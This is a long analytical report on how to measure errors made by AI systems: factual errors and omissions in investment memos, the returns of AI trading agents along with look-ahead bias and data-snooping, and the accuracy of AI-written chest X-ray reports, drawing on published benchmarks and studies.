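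For three of the agents, 75% to 88% of the refuted claims were incorrect figures, and most of the rest were incorrect growth calculations. Codex also stated, in 132 of its 402 refuted claims, that the company had not disclosed a figure that was in the bundle. Qwen made this error twice, and the other two agents never did. All four had instructions to write "not disclosed" instead of guessing when information was missing. This rule was meant to prevent hallucinations, but it may have made Codex more likely to stop searching too early. Without these 132 claims, Codex's refuted rate would be 1.2%, about the same as the other agents' rates.

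Of the four kinds of error the investment practitioner found, events from outside the reporting period are the hardest for this method to catch. If a memo on the first quarter mentions a merger from the third quarter, nothing in the first-quarter bundle contradicts it, so the software will probably label the claim unverified rather than refuted. The refuted rate can therefore miss an error that the memo's whole outlook depends on. The practitioner did not count how often each kind occurred or read any of Qwen's memos.

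### From wrong claims to wrong memos

Suppose that each claim has the same chance p of being wrong, whatever happens with the others. The chance that a claim is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all n claims in a memo are right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For Claude's memos, p is 1.28% and n averages 49.8, so the formula gives 47%.

| Agent | Claims per memo | Refuted claims | Memos with a refuted claim, by the formula | Memos with a refuted claim, observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
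|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

All the observed rates are lower than the formula predicts, because errors cluster. The difference is small for three of the agents and large for Codex. Its 25 worst memos, 7% of the total, each contain six or more refuted claims and together account for at least 37% of its errors. Errors can cluster when a memo repeats a false statement. Codex's Home Depot memo, for example, has seven refuted claims, but it makes the same false statement about comparable sales in three sections.

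Codex therefore has the highest claim-level error rate but the lowest document-level rate. It would suit a firm that discards any memo with an error, but would create more work for one that corrects errors individually. The document-level rate is more relevant for unsupervised use, because nobody corrects individual errors before release.

A second formula links the two rates without assuming independence. If an affected memo contains k wrong claims on average, the share of memos with an error is p × n / k. For Codex, this gives 1.77% × 63.2 / 3.02, or 37%.

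If errors are independent, only 1% of 50-claim memos will contain an error when the error rate per claim, p, is about 0.02%, or one wrong claim in 5,000. The four agents would have to make roughly 60 to 90 times fewer errors to reach this rate. If errors came in threes, as they do for Codex, one wrong claim in about 1,700 would meet the same target. Shorter memos are also less likely to contain an error, although they leave out more of the filing. At an error rate of 1.2% per claim, a ten-claim memo has an 11% chance of containing an error.

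### Tests that choose the questions

An agent that writes a memo chooses which claims to make, so it can fill the memo with headline figures that are easy to copy. Tests with set questions remove this choice, and error rates on them are higher.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid one figure in each of a set of sentences from the annual reports of 453 large US companies, then asked models to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. The hidden figure serves as the reference standard, so nobody has to write an answer key. Among models from mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of 2,406 figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. Claude was right 97% of the time when the answer was in a single table cell, but only 83% of the time when it had to compare periods or categories. The researchers kept only figures that all three models had judged answerable,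 which could have favoured these models, but the models did about as well on 300 figures that human experts had chosen.

Many of the weaker models' errors were of scale, such as $150 instead of $150 million. Correcting these alone would have raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 37% to 58%. Other errors came from faulty financial reasoning. One sentence described a fund that bought a 90% interest in a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The hidden figure was the price of the fund's interest. GPT-4.1 and Claude correctly calculated 90% of $62.1 million and gave the plausible answer of $55.9 million, but they overlooked the mortgage. Gemini worked out from a table that the debt was about $39.7 million, subtracted it from the price, and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million to get the correct answer, $20.2 million.

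An analyst also has to compare companies and follow one company over several years. In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 7,500 questions from 2,472 filings by 43 companies to test this. They gave 17 models the passages containing the answer, and three language models graded the replies. A "partial" answer is factually sound but omits important information, while an "incorrect" one contains a factual error. The table compares human experts with GPT-5, which was the most accurate model on the last two tasks. The few remaining replies were failures to answer.

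| Task | GPT-5: correct / partial / incorrect | Human experts: correct / partial / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Explain or calculate from one passage | 43% / 41% / 15% | 92% / 7% / 0.7% |
| Compare several companies | 44% / 27% / 29% | 83% / 15% / 2.5% |
| Follow one company over several years | 44% / 32% / 24% | 86% / 13% / 1.6% |

These figures are closer to a human baseline for this kind of work than restatements or audit inspections are. If experts made factual errors in 0.7% of the claims in a memo, and the errors were independent, about 30% of their 50-claim memos would contain at least one. This is only a rough guide, because answering a question is a different task from writing a memo that a colleague will edit. But it suggests that allowing errors in only 1% of memos would hold a machine to a much stricter standard than analysts meet without an editor.

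Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, correctly answered 57% of questions about a single passage, which was better than GPT-5, but only 3% of questions that compared companies. A firm that tested it only on single passages would greatly overestimate its ability to compare companies. When models compared figures across years, they made errors that readers could easily miss. In one example, a model found the right percentages, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years, which turned a fall into a rise.

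All these results depend on the model having the right passages. When Jiang and colleagues used search software to find the passages first, GPT-5 correctly answered at most 26% of the single-passage questions, 19% of the questions about several years and 11% of the company comparisons. For most of the comparison questions, the search found none of the passages needed. Luo and colleagues gave their agents the right documents, so a system that has to search a firm's archive could do worse than theirs.

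How well a model writes is a poor guide to its accuracy. *From Comprehension to Reasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents FinReasoning, a test of 4,800 items based on Chinese market data and research reports. Models had to find, explain and correct errors planted in long texts, answer questions from a database of share prices and company accounts, and write an open-ended analysis. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, had the highest score for analysis, 91.6 out of 100, but scored only 58.2 on the planted errors. GPT-5 scored 88.3 for checking statements against the database, 72.8 for calculations and 68.5 for applying financial rules to the data. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions and also graded the explanations, corrections and analyses. Two experts reviewed half of the grades and agreed with 83.7% of those, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

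*FAITH*, *Fin-RATE* and *FinReasoning* all tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released newer ones. The scores in these papers are therefore a more reliable guide to which tasks are hard for language models than to today's error rates.

### Scoring what a summary leaves out

A checker can see an omission when Codex falsely states that something was "not disclosed". But *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting omissions automatically, points out that an omitted fact usually leaves no text to verify. Some omission is also unavoidable. Luo and colleagues estimate that an agent read about 294,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each memo and wrote about 1,300, less than half a percent. A tester should therefore list what the summary needs to contain before seeing it.

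The simplest checklist is the same for every company. *FinDebate* (2025) scores reports on earnings calls for their coverage of revenue, profit, margins, management's forecasts and other highlights. This takes little work, but a general checklist won't include a lawsuit that matters to a particular company.

In *FinanceHarness*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) listed about six points that a report should cover for each of 400 research questions. A language model scores the report on each point from 0, if the report does not address it, to 4, if the report covers it fully with evidence. A report that fully covers four of six points and leaves out the other two earns 16 of 24 marks, or 67%. Even Claude Opus 5, a model from 2026, scored below 45%. Some points test whether the report anticipated later events, so part of the shortfall is poor forecasting. Making the lists is slow, as experts needed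 about 1.2 hours to check each question and its points. An average score can also hide a serious gap, because a report loses no more marks for leaving out a fraud inquiry than for leaving out a profit margin. For unsupervised use, a tester could label some points as essential and fail any report that leaves one out.

Another way to measure omissions is to check which facts from the source appear in the summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, split filings and earnings calls by S&P 100 companies into single facts of three kinds. Headline facts carry the main message, context facts qualify it, and the rest is boilerplate. "Profit rose 20%" would be a headline fact, and "mainly because the company sold a building" would be context. GPT-5.4-mini then summarized each document in bullet points, at about 4% to 5% of its original length. In the quarterly filings,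 context made up 25% of the facts in the source but only 9% of those in the summaries. A summary that leaves out context can mislead even if a claim-by-claim check finds no errors.

To test whether the missing facts mattered, Lee and colleagues had two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, judge each company as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the full document and once from the summary. For the filings, the judgement changed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when the models read the full document twice. For earnings calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%. The researchers then put the missing context facts back into the filing summaries that had changed a judgement. This restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in only 16% to 19%. Lost context therefore explains some of the changes,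 but not most of them.

Asking the summarising model to keep caveats and comparisons in a summary of the same length lowered the rate of changed judgements for filings from 31.5% to 21.2%. This change is easy to make, but the new rate is still three times the rate for rereading. Small language models made the decisions in the experiment, and investors might react differently. The researchers also treated the judgement from the full document as correct, although a model can misread a long filing.

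### Which errors are material

Luo and colleagues warn that their share of memos with a refuted claim does not measure how serious the errors are. A memo that gives a retailer 2,340 stores instead of 2,347 counts as much as one that turns a loss into a profit. The concept of materiality is meant to separate such cases. The usual reference for it in the United States is Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, issued by the SEC's staff in 1999. In it, the staff accept a rule of thumb, such as 5% of the item, as a starting point but warn companies and auditors against relying on a percentage alone. A smaller misstatement can be material if it hides a change in trend, turns a loss into a profit or conceals that the company missed analysts' forecasts. For example, if a company earned $1.00 per share and analysts had expected $1.01, a memo that gives $1.01 is wrong by only 1% but hides the miss.

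The bulletin covers companies' own accounts, but testers can apply the same reasoning to a memo. In the Home Depot case, the wrong figure for sales per square foot would probably change few investors' minds. The false statement that the company did not disclose comparable sales growth is more serious, because the memo reports that total sales rose 14.1%, and without the 0.8% figure a reader cannot see how little of this growth came from existing stores. Some claims that the software did not refute, such as the three impossible product-line figures, may matter as much.

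Judging materiality claim by claim takes expertise, and experts will disagree about borderline cases. The method of Lee and colleagues tests materiality more directly because it measures whether a decision changes. A tester could give one group of investors the memo as written and another a corrected version, and count an error as material if the groups decide differently. This would be too slow for thousands of claims but feasible for a sample of the refuted ones.

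The result could decide whether a system is ready. Under the invented costs that gave a limit of one harmful memo in 280, a set of 360 memos would be allowed about one harmful memo. Claude wrote 360 memos, and 146 of them had at least one refuted claim. Claude would meet the limit only if the errors in all but about one of those 146 were harmless, along with the omissions and undetected errors in the whole set. Luo and colleagues leave the weighting of errors by materiality to future work, so we cannot tell from their labels whether Claude meets the limit.

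## Testing AI investment decisions

A reviewer can check a memo's revenue figure against a filing, but no document can show, on the day an agent buys a share, whether the purchase was right. Even the later price is weak evidence. Suppose a share has a 55% chance of rising 10% over the next month and a 45% chance of falling 10%. Buying it is a good decision, with an average gain of 1%, but it loses money 45% of the time. If the odds were reversed, buying would be a bad decision but would still make money 45% of the time.

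Testers can still learn a good deal on the day if they separate four things that a decision has to get right.

| What to test | How to test it | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Compare the figures the agent used with the filing | The same day |
| Reasoning | Change a fact that matters and see whether the decision changes; change one that doesn't and see whether it stays the same | The same day |
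| Fit with the client's mandate and risk limits | Check each order against written limits, such as no borrowing and at most 5% in one company | The same day |
| Return after costs and risk | Compare the account with an index or another benchmark | After years |

Passing one test is poor evidence that an agent will pass the others. An agent could put the savings that a client needs for a house next spring into one technology stock, and the stock could double. The decision would still be wrong for that client, and a firm with a duty to the client would have breached it. An agent can also read every filing correctly, stay within every limit and still trail the market for years.

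Fit with the mandate is the easiest part to test on a large scale, because software can generate thousands of invented clients and check each order against the client's limits. If no order breaks a limit, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the breach rate, at least in situations like the simulated ones. Public tests of AI traders concentrate on returns. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes only a basic check of limits, in which the software rejects orders that exceed an agent's available cash and the agent has to revise them.

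### Benchmarks of analysts' work

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests facts and reasoning with 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. The agent searches company filings and the web, uses a calculator and writes an answer, which three language models then grade against a list of checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", and an answer scores zero if it fails any of them. At the last update, in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 65.4%. If an answer counts only when it passes every check, the best score is 55.8%, although another passage on the benchmark's web page gives 50.9%. As with whole memos, the stricter measure is the relevant one for unsupervised use.

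The best scores are 84.8% for analysing earnings, 52.0% for comparing companies' valuations and 34.5% for financial modelling, which includes estimating what a company is worth from its future cash flows. The models are worst at valuation, which is the closest of these tasks to an investment decision. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the test.

Even perfect analysis would not guarantee a good return. Share prices already reflect much of what public filings contain, so an investor gains little from a correct conclusion that everyone else has also reached. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) compared 21 models' results in stock trading with their places on LMArena, a ranking of general ability, and found almost no correlation (0.05). However, the trading lasted only 50 days, and luck over so short a period could hide a real link.

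Forecasts of company earnings fall between analysis and returns in how easily they can be checked, because the results arrive within weeks and depend less on investor sentiment than returns do. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, in a benchmark run by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha. Judging that figure would require comparing it with the score of a simple rule, such as always predicting good news.

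### Look-ahead bias

Investors usually test a strategy with a backtest, which replays past prices and records what the strategy would have earned. This works badly with a language model, because its training data may include the outcome. ThinkAdvisor gives the example of a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020. US share prices fell steeply that month as Covid spread, reached their low on 23 March and then recovered. If the model's answer is to buy on 24 March, that answer may come from later news reports in its training data. This problem is called look-ahead bias, and telling the model to ignore later events does not remove what it learned about them.

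One way to test for look-ahead bias is to hide which company a text is about. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) masked company names in news headlines before GPT-3.5 judged whether the news was good or bad for the share price. If memory of past prices had been improving the predictions, masking the names should have made them worse. Instead they got better, apparently because the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its reading of the headline. The paper concludes that GPT-3.5 was not good at using what it had memorised. That may not hold for newer models, which can also guess the company from the remaining details.

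*DatedGPT* (2026) uses a more direct method, comparing models whose training data stop before the test period with versions that also learned from later text. The later text raised the measured return of a portfolio based on one model's predictions from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). For another model, PIT-4B-FT, it raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.86 to 1.46 without any improvement in forecasting. The Sharpe ratio measures reward per unit of risk by dividing the average return above some alternative, such as government bills, by the standard deviation of that excess return. One model in the comparison, ChronoGPT, showed no such pattern, but its predictions were poor with or without the later text.

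Researchers can also alter the financial statements that a model reads. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) cites an experiment by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which such changes reduced the accuracy of models' predictions to chance, and takes this as a sign of memorisation. But a model that reasoned soundly from false figures would also fail to predict what happened to the company, so the result is convincing evidence of memorisation only if the changes were too small to affect a sound forecast.

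The cleanest solution is to test the model only on dates after its training data end. Chen and colleagues did this with market data from March to June 2025. But such a test soon goes out of date, because the next generation of models will have been trained on data from those months too.

### Why early backtests looked good

Besides look-ahead bias, a narrow choice of stocks and dates can make a backtest's results look too good. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, point out that earlier papers had tested their AI traders on a few famous stocks over a few months. TradingAgents, for instance, was tested on three stocks over three months. Tesla and Amazon are famous partly because their prices rose so much, and a test that leaves out companies that went bankrupt makes buying shares look safer than it was.

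The researchers reran an AI trader called FinMem on four stocks from October 2022 to April 2023, the period for which its makers had reported good results. They used two OpenAI models and included a normal broker's commission.

| Stock | Buy and hold | FinMem as first reported | Rerun with GPT-4o | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 5.3% | 19.9% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 16.2% | 32.5% |
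| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | −20.1% | 2.8% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | 12.8% | −7.1% |

All eight reruns earned less than the original report, and the larger model did better only on Microsoft.

Li and colleagues then extended the test to two decades, 2004 to 2024, and included companies that had since left the stock market. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding earned an average of 6.7% a year, while FinAgent, another AI trader, earned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. FinAgent beat buy and hold on stocks that had recently risen, with 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but its average Sharpe ratio was lower, at 0.10 against 0.38. The AI traders were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when markets fell. The researchers gave the models only news and prices from before each decision, but this did not remove what the models had learned in training. If that knowledge helped them,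 their results without it would be worse.

### Tests on live markets

In a live test, the agent trades as events happen, so nobody can know the outcome in advance. The start-up Nof1 runs the best-known live test, Alpha Arena. ForkLog covered its first season in *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* and the next, season 1.5, in *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a newer test. The table also includes the test by Chen and colleagues, which replays recorded data, but only from dates after training.

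| Test | Models | Market and period | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 13, with $100,000 each | 20 large US stocks, March–June 2025 | −2.8% to +2.5%; buy and hold +0.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, stocks | 21 | 15 large US stocks, August–October 2025 | +1.8% to +6.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, prediction market | 21 | Bets on events on Polymarket, same 50 trading days | −57.6% to +20.5% |
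| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 6, with $10,000 each | Cryptocurrencies, about two weeks to 3 November 2025 | −59% to +22%; four of six lost money |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | 8, with $10,000 in each of four contests | US technology stocks, two weeks to early December 2025 | 6 of 32 results in profit; about a third of all capital lost |
| HKU Business School | 10, with $100,000 each | Currencies, the S&P index and precious metals, six weeks from April 2026 | −15.1% to +9.9% |

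*StockBench* reports in its abstract that most models struggled to beat buying and holding, but in its own results 8 of 13 earned more. The margins were small. Kimi-K2, which the researchers ranked first overall, beat the buy-and-hold portfolio by 1.5 percentage points, while its return had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Its return also depended on how many stocks it could choose from. It lost 4.6% with five stocks, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5% with thirty. All 13 models had smaller falls from peak to trough than the buy-and-hold portfolio. This may reflect skill, but the models started in cash while the buy-and-hold portfolio was fully invested from the first day, and holding some cash reduces losses in a falling market.

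All 21 models that Yu and colleagues tested made money on stocks, probably more because the market rose than because the models chose well. The results do not include the return from simply holding the 15 stocks, so readers cannot separate the market's effect from the models' skill. Only four of the 21 models made a profit on the prediction market over the same days. GPT-4.1, which did best on stocks, lost 34% there.

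In season 1.5 of Alpha Arena, the winner, Grok 4.20, made money in all four contests, while the other seven models made a profit in only two of 28 attempts. In its best contest, Grok made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. At $0.99 per order, the minimum commission Li and colleagues used in their backtests, these trades would cost Grok about 1.6% of its $10,000 and Qwen about 14%. Many tests leave out trading costs. *LiveTradeBench* lets agents rebalance for free in its calculations, and HKU Business School announced its results without giving figures for trading costs or a market index.

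Good results also do not persist from one test to the next. DeepSeek came second in the first season of Alpha Arena with a gain of 5%, and last in the Hong Kong test with a loss of 15%. Grok lost 58% in the first season, and a newer version won the next. Some change is natural because the markets and model versions differed, but a firm could not have used any of these rankings to choose the winner of the next test. Accounts of a single contest can disagree too. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts ChatGPT's loss in the first season at 63%, while the final balance in ForkLog's list implies 59%. The Hong Kong announcement names Qwen as the most profitable model in one passage and Kimi in another.

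Defenders of AI trading can fairly object that these contests test the models under poor conditions. Jim Moran, who follows such contests on his blog Flat Circle, told Bloomberg, in the article ThinkAdvisor republished, that the same agents should do better inside a hedge fund, with access to private research and better order execution. *When Agents Trade* (2025) supports the idea that conditions matter. In its live tests on stocks and cryptocurrencies, the software built around a model affected the results more than the choice of model did, so a firm has to test the complete system it plans to use. Public contests may also miss the best systems, since anyone with a profitable strategy has good reason to keep it secret.

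### How long a convincing test takes

Suppose that an agent beats its benchmark by an average of m per year, and that this yearly margin has a standard deviation of s. Its Sharpe ratio S, measured against the benchmark, is m/s. After T years, the average margin has a standard error of s/√T. Dividing m by this error gives the t-value, which shows how far the result stands out from luck:

t = m / (s/√T) = S × √T

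Statisticians commonly ask for a t-value of about 2, which takes

T = (2/S)² years

An agent that beats the index by an average of 3% a year, with a standard deviation of 6%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and its expected t-value reaches 2 after 16 years. With a ratio of 1, this takes 4 years. Recording returns daily instead of yearly does not shorten these times, because the average daily margin is tiny compared with the daily swings. About half of such agents will still have a t-value below 2 at that point by chance. For an 80% chance of reaching 2, the agent with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 32 years.

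None of the live tests comes close. Fifty trading days are about a fifth of a year, so an agent would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.5 to reach a t-value of 2, and about 10 in a two-week contest. The highest ratio that Yu and colleagues found for stocks over the 50 days was 2.64, for GPT-4.1, which gives a t-value of about 1.2. That ratio compares the agent with short-term government debt rather than a stock index, so the test cannot establish that the best of the 21 models beat even that debt.

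Look-ahead bias can also make a test seem to need less data than it does. By the formula, PIT-4B-FT would need more than five years of data with a Sharpe ratio of 0.86, but would appear to need less than two with the inflated ratio of 1.46.

Developers replace their models within months, so nobody will test one model for 16 years. A firm could collect evidence faster by running an agent in many markets at once, but only if the results are independent, and the stocks in a portfolio of 20 US companies mostly rise and fall together. The firm could also treat a series of model versions as one system and judge its long-run record. But that record would include models that no longer exist, and the newest version could be worse than they were.

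### The best of many attempts

An agent with no skill has about a 2.3% chance of reaching a t-value of 2 by luck. Among N such independent agents, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.977^N, which is about 39% for 21 agents and about 90% for 100. The best of 100 unskilled agents will have a t-value of about 2.5 on average. Over four years, that corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of about 1.25, which looks like skill.

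Li and colleagues call this data-snooping bias. The mistake is especially easy to make with language models, because changing a prompt takes seconds and every new wording is another attempt. According to ThinkAdvisor, all 11 trading contests tracked by the blog Flat Circle had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. This is what one would expect if luck played a large part.

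A firm can correct for this by counting its attempts and requiring a higher t-value from the best one. With 100 attempts, a threshold of 3.5 keeps the overall chance of a false success at about 2.3%. The waiting time rises to (3.5/S)² years, which is 49 years for a Sharpe ratio (S) of 0.5 and 12 years for a ratio of 1. A faster method is to choose the best agent from past data and then test it alone on new data, where the ordinary threshold of 2 applies again. The firm must then accept that result, because adjusting the prompt afterwards restarts the count of attempts.

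### Different answers to the same question

A language model can also give different answers when given the same information on the same day. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) found that models produced drastically different trades from one run to the next, even when set to always choose the most probable next word. It concludes that a single live run is statistically unreliable. Small differences can grow, because an agent that buys on Monday starts Tuesday with different holdings from one that doesn't.

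If an agent makes different decisions from the same information, two customers with the same savings and instructions could end up with quite different portfolios, and the adviser could not explain the difference to either of them. Consistency is quicker to measure than returns. A tester can present the same morning's information 100 times and count how often the agent makes the same trade. An inconsistent agent may still stay within a client's limits every time, so the tester should look at the worst of the 100 decisions as well as the most common one.

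Agents can also behave too much alike. On 10 October 2025, all 21 agents in the study by Yu and colleagues lost money when share prices fell sharply. Most then moved money into cash and gave similar explanations about protecting against volatility. Three days later, most of the agents betting on whether there would be a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine abruptly switched from "no" to "yes", and made no profit from the switch. The models do differ in quieter conditions. In the latest Alpha Arena contests, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini would also bet on falling prices and Qwen would trade with large amounts of borrowed money.

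Human investors also sell when prices fall, and the study had no human group for comparison. But agents can react within seconds, and Robinhood's run on models from only two companies. If thousands of them sell the same stock at once, they push its price down and each gets less for its shares. Testing a single agent cannot reveal this loss, because testers assume, as Yu and colleagues do, that the agent's trades don't affect prices. Anyone testing an agent that many customers will use should therefore also simulate thousands of copies trading together.

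### What rule-based trading proves

Software has long traded without a person approving each order. Index funds use it to buy the shares in their index, and brokers use it to split large orders into small ones over a day. ThinkAdvisor notes that most actively managed funds trail the broad market, so human judgement does not set a high standard. A manager who cannot reliably tell a good trade from a bad one will also catch few of an agent's bad trades, so approving each stock pick is hardly worth a reviewer's time. A reviewer may still catch a misread filing or an order that breaks the client's limits.

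This is a good argument against relying on human approval, but it does little to justify using an AI stock picker. Investors who do not trust human managers can already buy a cheap index fund, so an agent has to beat the index after costs, not just match the average manager. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the AI trading bots he follows had yet shown a lasting advantage.

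Some safeguards from rule-based trading, such as a cap on order size or a shutdown switch, work just as well for a generative agent because they act on the order itself, whatever produced it. Approving a strategy in advance is harder with a generative agent. Anyone can read a rule such as "buy $100 of this stock whenever it drops 2% in a day", work out what it will do in a crash and test it on prices from 2008, which played no part in creating the rule. A generative agent responds to an unlimited variety of news, may act differently when the test is repeated and was probably trained on information about 2008.

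A firm can recover some of this predictability by having the model write a trading strategy as program code, an approach that *AlphaForgeBench* evaluates. A person can then review the code once, and it will make the same trade whenever it receives the same data. The code may still contain hindsight, because a model whose training data shows which stocks did well can write a rule that would have chosen them, so the code also needs to be tested on new data. An agent that only keeps a client's savings at 60% shares and 40% bonds avoids most of the problem because it doesn't try to predict prices, and testers can check nearly everything it does against the client's instructions on the same day.

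## Measuring errors in AI readings of medical images

It can take years to learn whether an investment decision was sound, but a CT scan taken the same day as a chest X-ray can show what the X-ray report got wrong. Few patients have both, so most tests of AI-written reports rely on weaker evidence, such as another radiologist's opinion. The error rate that testers find depends a good deal on the evidence they use.

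### How testers score a report

Testers combine several measures because a single check can miss errors. Suppose a patient has a small tumour behind the heart, where it barely shows on an X-ray, and an AI report describes the lungs as clear and "unchanged since March". A radiologist who compares the report with the X-ray may agree that the lungs look clear, while a CT scan would reveal the tumour. If the model never received an image from March, "unchanged since March" is a second error, which neither check would expose.

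| Measure | What testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded peer review | Radiologists who don't know who wrote the report compare it with the image and grade any disagreement | Disease that the reviewers cannot see either |
| Acceptability | Radiologists decide whether they would use the report as written, after edits or not at all | The cause of a low grade, which may be a wrong finding or awkward wording |
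| Hallucinations | Radiologists look for content that the model could not have got from the image | Omissions |
| Sensitivity and specificity for each finding | Testers compare the findings in the report with a stronger test, such as CT | Findings that are not on the testers' list, and errors of size or wording |

Many testers use RADPEER, a scale that the American College of Radiology developed for peer review among radiologists. A score of 1 means that the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 that the report contains an understandable miss, and 3 that it contains an unacceptable one. An added "a" marks a disagreement that is unlikely to matter clinically, and "b" marks one that probably does, so the worst grade is 3b.

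Studies often count a report as acceptable if it needs no more than minor edits. For unsupervised use, testers should count only the reports that radiologists would accept as written, because nobody will edit them.

### Similar wording and exam marks

Peer review is slow, so developers often use software to compare a generated report with one that a radiologist wrote. BLEU, one of the oldest scores, counts the word sequences that two texts share. "Small pneumothorax on the left" and "Small pneumothorax on the right" share four of their five words, but a doctor who relied on the wrong one could put a drain into the healthy side of the chest. "The left lung has partly collapsed" describes the same condition as the first phrase but shares hardly any words with it. Other scores convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. These scores work better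 with paraphrases but can still miss errors. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the contents of written reports into templates, and five trainee radiologists corrected the results. For X-ray reports, the average similarity between the model's version and the corrected one was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet the trainees changed something in 92% of these reports, and the score does not show which changes mattered.

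Newer software compares the findings extracted from the AI's and the radiologist's reports, or has a language model count the clinically significant errors. Both methods still treat the radiologist's report as correct, even though it can omit findings. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists' reports at a Seoul emergency department mentioned fluid around the lungs in only 87 of the 202 patients whose CT scans showed it. A model that reproduced those reports word for word would get a perfect similarity score but miss the fluid in the other 115 patients.

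Exams avoid the problem of wording by asking for a diagnosis. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own X-ray model, uses a mock version of the British qualifying exam for radiologists. In the format used until 2025, candidates had 35 minutes for 30 X-rays, about half of them normal, and wrote either "normal" or the key diagnosis for each. Each correct answer earned two marks and the pass mark was 54 out of 60, so a candidate could get three wrong and still pass. The developer also simulates the current format, which cannot measure how often a model raises false alarms about healthy patients because all 25 cases are abnormal.

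### The Seoul study

Lim and colleagues studied 478 adults who came to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025. All had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Five vision-language models each wrote a report from the frontal X-ray alone. One of them, AIRead, is a commercial model from the Korean company Soombit.ai, and the other four are free to download. Three thoracic radiologists each graded these reports and the hospital's original ones in random order, without knowing the source, which produced 1,434 ratings per source.

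| Source | Unacceptable, clinically significant misses (3b) | Acceptable as written | Hallucinations | Clear language | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 5 words |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 82.9% | 10 words |
| MedGemma (Google DeepMind) | 16.8% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 69.7% | 275 words |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 24.5% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 78.4% | 19 words |
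| MedVersa (Harvard) | 25.9% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% | 46 words |
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 43.0% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 88.0% | 32 words |

AIRead did better than the radiologists' reports on misses and acceptability, and the other four models had more misses. Good writing did not indicate accuracy. Lingshu's language was among the clearest, but it had the most misses, including a large collapsed lung in a 26-year-old man.

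These percentages are shares of ratings, so they don't show how many patients received a bad report. AIRead's 5.3% comes from 76 ratings, which could represent from about 26 patients, if all three readers always objected to the same reports, to 76 patients (16%), if they always objected to different ones. Even 5.3% is about 15 times the 0.36% limit in the invented cost example, although the radiologists' own reports would exceed it by more.

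The hallucination rates depend on a narrow definition. Lim and colleagues counted only information that no single frontal X-ray could provide, such as a comparison with an earlier exam, the patient's history or a measurement in centimetres. When Lingshu reported a breathing tube in a patient who had none, they counted this as a false positive, not a hallucination. A broader definition that covered any content the image does not support would give higher rates. The narrow definition put MAIRA-2 at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it to use earlier images and a side view, and it received neither. At least some of its hallucinations were comparisons with earlier images.

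After the readers had finished, thoracic radiologists reviewed the CT scans for 15 kinds of abnormality, and software checked the X-ray reports for the same 15. The table shows nine of these.

| Finding on CT | Patients | In radiologists' reports | In AIRead's reports | In the other models' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity, such as pneumonia | 257 | 156 | 200 | 42–197 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 202 | 87 | 138 | 43–145 |
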